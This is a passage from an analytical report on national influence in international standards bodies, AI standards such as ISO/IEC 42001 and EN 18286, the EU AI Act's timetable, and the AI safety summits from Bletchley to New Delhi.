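The timetable can matter as much as the wording of a draft. Eight weeks for comments may be enough for a national body with paid specialists, but not for one that has to translate the draft and find volunteers to read it. A secretariat can propose a longer period or schedule the next meeting immediately afterwards. Delay is also a risk for a project's supporters, because late projects are cancelled automatically unless they get an extension, as the Japanese Standards Association's *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (2026) notes.

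A secretariat can also help decide which subjects get standards. A committee can create a subcommittee only if a national body offers to run it. In January 2026 the management board ratified a new subcommittee on human dignity and gave its secretariat to the British Standards Institution, according to ISO (2026). Any national body with a strong interest in a subject and enough staff can offer to run a subcommittee, but one without the staff has to persuade another national body to do it.

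The neutrality rules limit how office-holders may use these powers. A chair must "act in a purely international capacity, divesting him or herself of a national position", according to a rule quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). A chair therefore cannot also speak for a national delegation in the same committee. Secretariats and convenors have a similar duty of neutrality. But the national body that runs a committee can still send a delegation to it and vote. For example, a DIN employee can manage a committee impartially while a German delegation argues for what German industry wants.

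A chair need not come from the country that holds the secretariat. Iran's national body, which holds the secretariat of the cosmetics committee, has renominated Uli Osterwalder, a European sunscreen specialist, as chair until 2028. The 2026 rules require an open call for convenors, which makes it harder to fill the post by private arrangement. Deliberate favouritism is risky because other experts can see the comments and appeal. The rules are less effective against a convenor who sincerely believes that the method used in their own country is the most sensible.

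### Who holds the posts

ISO (2024) gives these figures for the end of 2023:

| Country | Secretariats | Working-group convenorships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 416 | 509 |
| Germany | 133 | 367 | 500 |
| China | 81 | 292 | 373 |
| Japan | 81 | 228 | 309 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 229 | 304 |
| France | 82 | 220 | 302 |
| Sweden | 26 | 48 | 74 |
| India | 11 | 18 | 29 |

The top six countries held about 70 percent of both kinds of post, although ISO had 169 members. At the IEC in 2024, Germany had 38 secretariats, the United States 27 and China 15, which put China sixth.

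The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, collected more than two decades of such figures from annual reports, archived web pages and the publications of national bodies. It found that China's posts at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, and that China overtook Japan, France and Britain between 2019 and 2022. China had 66 secretariats and 215 convenorships in 2020, according to ISO, so it gained 92 posts over the next three years, 77 of them convenorships.

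China has also become a participating member (P-member) of more ISO committees than any of the large Western countries. Its memberships rose from 465 in 2005 to 763 in 2024, which is nearly all of ISO's committees (there were 766 at the end of 2023). At the IEC it was a participating member of 195 of 216 committees, about as many as Germany and France. P-membership shows little about influence, because a country has the same status whether it sends one delegate who reads the papers or five who write them.

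The centre's totals also count a secretariat and a convenorship equally, although a secretariat can last for decades and a working group may dissolve when it finishes its project. They give a committee on batteries the same weight as one on an obscure kind of valve. Still, China's rise is large enough to leave little doubt that something has changed, mostly in China's own position. In 2023 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still had 84 percent of ISO's posts, and countries outside the OECD other than China had 4.5 percent between them.

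### Why another count puts the United States far ahead

Counting votes gives a very different result. In *Standardizing the Future*, a report from the Atlantic Council in Washington, Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) measured nine countries' shares of the full voting members in 39 bodies that write technology standards, as of July 2021. The United States had at least half the votes in 11 bodies, and none of the other eight had half in any.

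Many of the 39 bodies have companies as members, and Neaher and colleagues assigned each company's vote to the country of its headquarters. But American companies do not necessarily vote together, and two chip makers from California may be each other's main opponents. Neaher and colleagues also warn against comparing these bodies with those whose members are national organisations. Their partner in the report was the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes the American technology industry, but their finding does not especially help an industry that wants Washington to worry about China.

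At ISO the method gives both the United States and China about 1 percent of the votes, because each has one. It therefore misses the 93 secretariats of one and the 81 of the other. The figures below, which come from the two reports and ISO's own table, show how much the comparison depends on the measure:

| What the figure measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in a ballot of all ISO's members | 1 | 1 |
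| ISO secretariats, 2023 | 93 | 81 |
| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| Seats on the IEEE's standards board, 2021 | 67% | 17% |
| Chairs of IETF working groups, 2021 | 56% | 3% |
| Voting members of 3GPP, 2021 | 13% | 19% |
| Rapporteurs in the ITU's standards sector, 2021 | 4% | 28% |

A rapporteur in the ITU's study groups leads the drafting on a particular question, much as a convenor would. China does best in telecommunications, where Huawei and ZTE are among the leading suppliers. American engineers hold most of the posts at the IETF and the IEEE, which both began in the United States.

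The number of proposals is another measure of influence, and probably the easiest to inflate. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to the ITU's standards sector rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, according to a study that the United States Studies Centre cites. But a contribution can be a complete draft or a minor suggestion, and many never become standards. Counting published standards would also be misleading, because a standard used in every mobile phone would count the same as one that manufacturers ignore. Adoption is the best evidence of influence, but it takes years to appear and nobody tracks it systematically.

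Researchers count posts such as secretariats and chairs largely because those figures are available, whereas ISO and the IEC do not publish how each national body votes or which proposals it submits.

### A domestic system that fits

Mattli and Büthe's *Setting International Standards* (2003) offers a reason a country might have more influence than its economic size suggests. They argue that firms do better when their country's standards system has the same structure as the international one. At ISO and the IEC, each country has a single member, which passes news to its companies and carries their views back.

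Germany, France and Britain each have a central national body whose committees correspond to ISO's, so a German manufacturer can learn of a project early and help to form a single German position. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards, and many compete for users. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country at ISO and has accredited more than 200 of these organisations, but it cannot order them to agree. Some earn money by selling their own standards, so they have little reason to help an international standard replace them. An American company may therefore hear of a project late, when the draft is already hard to change.

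*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Büthe and Mattli, reports on surveys that asked American and European companies how early they learned of new international product and accounting standards and how much influence they had. In product standards, European firms generally heard earlier and reported more influence. American firms were more likely to have to adapt to a text that others had shaped.

Europe's greater number of votes could also explain that result. The accounting survey helps test this explanation because the International Accounting Standards Board does not give countries votes. In accounting, the United States had the more centralised system, with a single main private standard-setter, while practices in continental Europe were more fragmented, and American firms reported more influence than their continental rivals did. This reversal is good evidence for the theory, although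 the size of American capital markets could have contributed to it. The surveys also relied on companies' beliefs about their own influence, which may be wrong.

China's record suggests that centralisation is not enough to succeed at ISO. Its system is even more centralised than Germany's. The Standardization Administration of China is a government agency, and the state can tell companies, universities and laboratories to work on the same project. China's system was already highly centralised when it had 21 posts in 1998 and when it lost the WAPI ballot in 2006. India's national body is also part of the government, which has wanted more leadership positions since at least 2018, but India had only 29 posts at ISO in 2023 and no secretariats at the IEC in 2024.

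China gained posts as its industry and research grew. The United States Studies Centre compared countries' leadership posts with their patents and scientific articles. European countries, especially Germany, had more posts than their patents would predict, while China, Japan, South Korea and the United States had fewer. The difference between Germany and the United States fits Mattli and Büthe's theory. The Asian countries fit it less well, since their systems are also centralised. Europe's early start probably also matters, because a national body that has run a committee since the 1950s has experienced staff and little reason to give up the role.

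A centralised system seems to help a country that already has capable companies. It can tell experts about a project, coordinate their comments and pay their fares, but it cannot supply knowledge that the country's industry lacks.

### Does China control standards bodies?

The Chinese government certainly wants more influence and spends money to get it. The US Congress required a study of this, Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022). Exovera, a subsidiary of an American defence contractor, found that several levels of Chinese government pay organisations to contribute to standards, with the largest awards for international ones. Official documents include among the measures of success the numbers of Chinese office-holders, Chinese standards that become international ones, and votes "expected and cast".

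Targets like these also tend to produce many poor proposals, because a company that gets paid for submitting a proposal has less reason to care whether anyone uses the result. In submissions to the American study, ITU participants complained that dozens of low-quality texts were clogging the organization's groups.

Evidence on whether Chinese companies vote together is mixed. In 2016 the companies in 3GPP had to choose methods for correcting transmission errors in 5G networks. Huawei favoured polar codes, while Qualcomm and others favoured LDPC. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, backed LDPC in an early round and polar codes in a later one. 3GPP chose LDPC for data and polar codes for control signals. In 2018, Chinese internet users learned that Lenovo had first backed LDPC and accused it of disloyalty. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company and agreed that Chinese firms should unite.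 Lenovo had evidently been free to disagree with Huawei in 2016, but after such a campaign a company might hesitate to do so again.

China has failed to get some of what it wanted even in the ITU, where it holds the most posts and makes the most proposals. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed work on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and the IETF objected, and the ITU did not adopt it. Less prominent proposals may have more effect. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy.

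Exovera found that no country was as dominant in ISO as China was in the ITU. It considered the effect of China's strategy on international bodies unclear. American companies consulted for the study thought ISO and the IEC had rules strong enough to resist improper influence, according to the United States Studies Centre. These judgments carry some weight because neither Exovera nor the companies had an obvious reason to play down Chinese power. But they date from 2022, and the number of posts China held was still rising.

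Western companies and governments also coordinate. Microsoft's campaign for OOXML reached national committees in many countries, whether or not all its methods were proper. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of an American company with experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could pay for employees to serve on a different national delegation in each place. European national bodies already work together in CEN and CENELEC, which can develop a text in parallel with ISO or the IEC. The Australian government wants standards to reflect Australia's "values, innovations and expertise", and the White House's 2024 plan included incentives to take part in standards work.

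These comparisons weaken the charge that China is doing something unprecedented, but the cases are not identical. A Chinese company that ignored its government's wishes would have more to fear than an American one. Some Western losses also have other causes. American export controls, which were meant to keep technology from China, led US experts to withdraw from some projects that included blacklisted Chinese companies, leaving Chinese experts with fewer opponents. This continued until the US government introduced an exemption for standards work in 2022.

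The evidence supports the claim that China has become one of several leading countries at ISO and the IEC and the most active country in the ITU's standards work, but not that it controls any of the three.

### A comparison with senior posts at the UN

Paul Novosad and Eric Werker's *Who Runs the International System?* (2019) records the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat, another organisation whose staff are supposed to be neutral, from 1947 to 2007. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government. Governments still lobby to have their citizens appointed, presumably because they expect some benefit.

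Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states were the most overrepresented. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all helped predict a country's share of posts. The distribution changed slowly, although American influence declined.

ISO's figures show a similar advantage for small, rich countries. Sweden has about 2.5 secretariats per million people and Switzerland about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for Germany and less than 0.1 for China. Sweden, with ten million people, runs more than twice as many ISO committees as India. A ranking by total posts hides this because it puts the largest economies at the top.

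The reasons probably differ. The UN pays its senior officials, so governments compete for a limited number of well-paid positions. A national body that wants an ISO secretariat has to provide the staff itself, and in some fields only one may volunteer. Sweden may therefore hold a secretariat mainly because Swedish companies consider the subject worth paying for. Posts at ISO have also shifted faster than Novosad and Werker's findings on the UN would suggest, at least for a country as determined as China.

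### Formal authority obtained with money and skill

Paraguay's national body has the same right as Germany's to offer to run a committee. They differ in whether they can supply a manager, experts and money for several years, and in whether the management board believes they can. Germany's success in obtaining secretariats therefore counts mostly as informal influence under the definitions used here.

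Once DIN has the secretariat, it can nominate the chair, prepare the agenda and send out drafts for comment, which the other members of the committee cannot do. These powers are formal authority because the written rules grant them, but they are limited. A secretariat cannot adopt a standard or block one that enough members support, and the management board can reassign the job. A country that uses its resources to obtain a secretariat thus gains a modest formal power, but its influence on the wording comes mostly from experience, timing and good relations with the experts, which are informal.

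The posts also affect a country's formal rank in ISO. The Japanese Standards Association explains that ISO sorts its members into four groups by their dues, the secretariats they hold and their P-memberships. Members in the top group have permanent seats on ISO's Council. They are China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same six that hold most of the posts. The other members must stand for election, and Brazil, Sweden, Colombia and Uganda won seats for 2026 to 2028.

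This is the kind of inner tier Viola expects in a growing organisation, and countries qualify for it by meeting a criterion, as at the IAEA. It has adapted faster than the IAEA's board, as China gained a permanent seat on the Council in 2008 and on the technical management board in 2013. The management board allocates the secretariats of new committees, so the countries that already run the most committees always take part in deciding who runs the next one.

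## Standards for AI

ISO and the IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, where each country has one vote. Its standards are voluntary, but legislators, especially in the EU, have begun to attach legal consequences to AI standards, which makes it more important who writes them.

### Who runs SC 42

JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, created it by resolution at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the same resolution made Wael Diab chair of SC 42. ANSI, the US national body, provided the committee manager. Diab's current term runs until the end of 2027, when he will have been chair for ten years.

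*Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that the secretariat was "hotly contested" before ANSI obtained it. The paper does not name the other candidates, but it implies that China was one by describing Diab's appointment and the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, in April 2018, as a consolation for China. Diab was then a senior director at Huawei, but JTC 1 lists him under the US national body. A count by national body would therefore credit the chair to the United States, while a count by employer would have credited it to China at the time.

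ANSI also manages JTC 1, and ISO has appointed ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, to chair it from 2027 to 2029. Countries share the working groups more evenly. These were the convenors of the five main groups in November 2024:

| Group | Subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundations, including terminology | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
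| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |

SC 42 also runs five groups jointly with other committees. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Switzerland each supplied a convenor on SC 42's side.

Most project editors were European, at least in the early years. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven texts. British experts edited four, German and French experts two each, and Chinese, Indian and Japanese experts one each. None was American. The US thus held the chair and the secretariat while experts from other countries did much of the drafting. This is what one would expect from Mattli and Büthe's account of Europe's well-organised national bodies.

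Ireland has led SC 42's work on trustworthiness from the start. This gives little support to the worry Ding and colleagues raised in 2018, that including social and ethical questions in the committee's broad remit would give Chinese participants influence over them. China has had more visible success with technical subjects. Its representatives proposed work on knowledge maps at the first meeting, and in 2020 SC 42 approved a standard on the architecture of knowledge engineering, in the group China convenes. The standard probably grew out of that proposal, although the committee's summaries do not confirm this.

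SC 42 had 19 participating members at its first meeting. By December 2020 it had 31, with 16 observers, according to ISO, and by August 2024 it had 39, with 26 observers. The participants include the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The EU is not a member, but the European Commission can read the committee's documents as a liaison organisation. The trade union confederation ETUC and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, have the same status.

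### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its AI. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project a year later. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. An organisation that follows it has to:

1. decide which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities
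2. set criteria for acceptable risk and assess its own risks against them
3. assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society
4. choose measures to deal with the risks, compare them with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and justify any control it leaves out
5. check the results through internal audits and management reviews, and correct what has gone wrong.

An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The AI company Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate in January 2025, but a hospital that merely uses AI to schedule appointments could obtain one too. The auditor checks whether the organisation has a sound process and follows it, not whether a particular model is safe.

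The standard therefore contains little about the most capable models. For example, it has no test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no level of capability at which a company must stop. Each company sets its own limits, because the same text has to suit companies of every size and kind.

Timing also mattered, since SC 42 approved the project two years before ChatGPT appeared. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies other obstacles in the committee's procedures. SC 42 responds to proposals from its members instead of setting its own agenda, and ISO usually revises a standard only every five years. Most national bodies also lack deep expertise in AI, so they depend on domestic companies for advice. In some areas there was nothing ready to standardise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and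 Technology (NIST) considered practices for testing and incident response ready for standards, but thought methods for interpreting what happens inside a model needed more basic research.

### How an AI standard becomes hard to avoid

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or control critical infrastructure. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that set out these requirements in technical detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes them, and Denmark's national body runs its secretariat.

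According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard reflects the law before the standard can give companies a presumption of compliance. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance by other means, which is likely to take more time and legal advice.

The Commission originally wanted the texts by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed that date by a wide margin. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called "exceptional and temporary" measures to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passed the enquiry vote could skip the final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. A smaller drafting group was to finish the most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned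 this could undermine consensus.

Their concern is reasonable because a country that objects to a clause normally has a chance to change it before publication. Under the shortcut, it can still vote against the whole draft, but if the draft passes, the clause takes effect and the country must argue for a correction in the next edition. This gives those who wrote the first draft more influence.

The late standards also helped to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems, although the committee writing the standards had no power to amend the law. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Governments and the European Parliament agreed.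 Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery. Companies had also lobbied for looser rules, and the US government had raised concerns, so the missing standards were probably not the only reason for the postponement.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready sooner than planned. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. When it went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*, gave January 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal. A later iTeh Standards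 entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that an approval vote closed in June, so the standard apparently went through a final vote after all.

EN 18286 is one of the first standards in a series that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, according to EVS, Estonia's national standards body. Following it gives a company a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, but not with the Act's other requirements.

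American states have created weaker links between standards and law. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework as benchmarks for a company's risk management. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they take national and international standards into account, but it doesn't specify which standards they must follow.

### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

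When ISO/IEC 42001 came out, CEN and CENELEC could have adopted it and offered it to the Commission as the standard for Article 17. Their agreements with ISO and the IEC allow this, and JTC 21 has developed a text on logging jointly with SC 42. But JTC 21 wrote its own standard for quality management. The standards expert adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "home-grown" and notes that it overtook the joint text on logging on the way to a vote.

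The disagreement was about what counts as a risk. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in 2024 that international AI standards mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank might rate a biased lending model as a small risk because few customers would sue, even though the Act is concerned with the unfair refusals themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on individuals, but each organisation decides how much weight to give them.

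Two standards now have overlapping purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 remains the voluntary standard worldwide, and EN 18286 has legal effect in a market of about 450 million people. The EU did not have to win a vote in SC 42 to get the text it wanted, because companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe must comply with European law. Paraguay could also write its own standard for quality management, but few foreign developers would change their methods to suit it. Drezner's argument about market size predicts this result.

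The case is limited evidence of a hierarchy among states. The national bodies of EU countries sit in both committees, and several of their experts helped to write the international AI standards, so nobody simply outvoted the Europeans. It was mainly the Commission, which has no vote at ISO, that disputed a text European national bodies had helped to shape. Open clashes between national delegations within SC 42 are harder to observe because national bodies' votes are unpublished. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. Unanimity at that stage is weak evidence of agreement, because the experts will usually have settled their differences in the working groups.

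### Who sits in the European committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that of 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The members included employees of Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon.

These figures count participants and don't show whose positions prevailed. The companies have different interests. A small European software firm, for example, may favour strict documentation rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. National bodies also make the final decisions, and their votes on European standards depend partly on population. But drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, and a large company can assign staff to them much more easily than a charity can. The standards also have to settle questions in which the companies have a direct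 interest, such as how much bias a provider must test for.

A complaint about this process reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, according to the Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission, and they came after the first standard had taken effect.

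### American, Chinese and European strategies

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

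The complaint about Chinese companies applies much more to the ITU than to SC 42, where an American body runs the secretariat and China convened one of the five main groups. The plan also relies on companies that the government does not direct. American experts generally attend ISO meetings through ANSI, a private organisation, and their employers decide whether to pay for the trip.

In 2025 NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts", preliminary texts that its staff prepare with public comments and then offer to private standards bodies. This could give American views an early advantage without giving the United States an extra vote. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, has an official task of helping to secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on AI agents, systems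 that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies.

In China, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the industry ministry, coordinates the companies. In January 2018 it led more than two dozen companies, associations and universities in writing a white paper on AI standards. Most of the drafters came from the private sector, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. CESI then brought a large delegation to SC 42's first meeting and presented the paper there.

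Ding and colleagues identify several reasons for this effort. A company whose patents become part of a standard can collect royalties, and testing rules may prevent accidents that would turn the public against AI. Chinese officials also wanted a "right to speak" on AI because they felt absent when others wrote the internet's rules. At home, the government uses standards much like regulation. It has developed a standard with tests that a generative AI model must pass before its provider can register it.

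The EU begins with a law and then asks standards bodies to supply the details. This guarantees European standards a market and gives foreign companies a strong reason to join European committees. It also makes the standards depend on a political timetable, which American companies do not face when they write voluntary standards.

### What the ITU decided in Doha

ITU members failed to agree on an AI resolution at their main conference in 2018 but adopted one four years later, *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. By the spring of 2026, the secretariat was asking for additional money for its AI work, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*.

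Before the conference in Doha in November 2026, governments disagreed about how far the ITU's mandate should extend. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) accepted studies on AI as long as they stayed within the ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate work elsewhere. The Internet Society supports the private bodies that write internet protocols, so it has an interest in a narrow mandate.

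The 179 participating states reached consensus. According to IT-Online, they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, help developing countries build skills, and support international AI standards "for more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies. That wording connects the standards to networks and services, which the ITU already covers. The published priorities do not mention dangerous capabilities or tests of advanced models. The outcome is compatible with what the Internet Society wanted, though governments that favour a larger role for the ITU can also cite its work on AI standards as a foundation.

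Developing countries got more from the ITU than from SC 42 on the questions they cared about. Egypt proposed a separate resolution on AI for the ITU's development sector, answered other governments' concerns and won consensus, as MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports. The resolution directs the sector to provide training and technical help. Richer members had little reason to block it, because it places no obligation on their companies.

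### The proposal for testing institutes

Government testing institutes have the technical expertise that most national standards bodies lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* therefore proposed that they help to write standards, and compared three possible groups of countries:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
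|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

By these ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, the small group of mostly rich allies could agree on safety thresholds fastest, but other countries, especially China, would be most likely to reject them. The proposal suggests the group could later submit its texts to SC 42 to make them international. By then SC 42's other members would be commenting on a finished draft, much as small countries did in the last stages of the Uruguay Round.

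Negotiations that include China would be more likely to produce rules that the leading companies on both sides follow. The proposal recommends that these negotiations cover modest subjects, such as incident plans, because these might build trust without requiring agreement on values. Working through SC 42 would be the easiest arrangement to set up but the slowest to produce results. The institutes could only advise their national bodies there and have their experts nominated to working groups.

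The AI safety institutes have not become a joint standards body since 2024. Most would have needed a wider mandate and more staff to do so. The United States did give its institute a larger role in standards, but to advance American interests, which makes a common text with China less likely. The institutes' network has concentrated on testing methods.

Britain came closest to having a small group write first and seek wider approval later, though its testing institute did not lead the work. Its technology ministry and its cybersecurity agency published a code of practice for securing AI systems in January 2025. They took it to ETSI, which issued a technical specification based on it that April. A single government with a good draft could move much faster than JTC 21, although AI security was a less divisive subject than safety thresholds would be.

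### Who sets the terms for the most capable models

For high-risk uses of AI in Europe, governments decide what a product must achieve, and a committee with many company experts works out how to achieve it. Companies that build the most capable general models have more freedom. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy in 2023 that named dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company would take if its models reached them. No standards body had written such thresholds, and the companies could revise their own without anyone else's approval.

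The EU has reduced this freedom somewhat. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and limit serious risks, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter must define levels of risk and tell the Commission which it considers acceptable and why. The company proposes these limits itself, and the Commission can question them.

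China's registration tests are the clearest case of a state deciding what a model must pass. They mostly check whether a model produces forbidden content, which shows that a government can impose detailed tests when it knows what it wants to prevent. They do not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

The laboratories' advantage comes mainly from knowledge. They have the models, the computing power to test them and many of the people who understand the results. A national delegation that disagrees with a proposed threshold may have no evidence of its own. The United States also benefits, because many of the leading laboratories are American, but this doesn't amount to control, since Washington has not made them follow any particular safety standard. A government with a large market could still turn a technical threshold into law, as the EU did with quality management, once its experts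 could say what the threshold should be.

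## AI safety summits and the network of government testing institutes

Since 2023 governments have held four summits on advanced AI. The summits have no charter, fixed membership or votes, so no government has formal authority over another. A government could still have more influence than the others if it decides who is invited, drafts the joint statement, or has a signature that all the others want.

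| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

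### What the host decides

Britain convened and chaired the first summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries agreed on the declaration on the opening day, so officials had almost certainly settled the wording beforehand. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China despite objections within his own party. Russia is not among the countries listed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

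A country that isn't invited to an AI summit cannot appeal to its membership, as South Africa could when the United States left it out of the G20 summit. A host can also choose to open a summit widely. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes Bletchley as a closed event and reports that India opened its summit to 300,000 people.

Governments become hosts by volunteering and paying for the summit. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to hold the 2027 summit and left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland has budgeted six million francs, which a small rich state can easily afford. Neither the United States nor China has hosted a summit, so middle-sized powers have had the host's control over guests and themes.

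Each host could also change the summit's focus. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, ministers gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety, but they also wrote the summits' most specific passage on danger. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds and gave more space to access, trust and energy use. The New Delhi declaration uses neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk".

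Companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the limits beyond which they would consider a model too dangerous. In New Delhi, companies made voluntary commitments, the first of which was to share data on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

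This shift appears to predate President Trump's return to office, though his administration has argued loudly for it. France had already named its meeting the "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the Seoul Declaration used that title, eight months before he returned. Brookings also points to governments that want to use AI and fear exclusion from it. For a country with no company near the frontier, getting cheap access to models may be more urgent than addressing the dangers of future ones.

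### A smaller meeting inside the larger one

A smaller group met on the second day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, is not on the list.

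The smaller group divided up the work of testing. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the advanced models developed in their own countries, working where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They would plan to share results with the countries where companies would sell the model, if they could do so safely. The statement preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens, but in practice a country that only uses advanced models would depend on what the countries that build them chose to share.

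The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces it alongside the ministers' statement, which 27 countries endorsed. Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (MLex, 2024). One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the companies' commitments.

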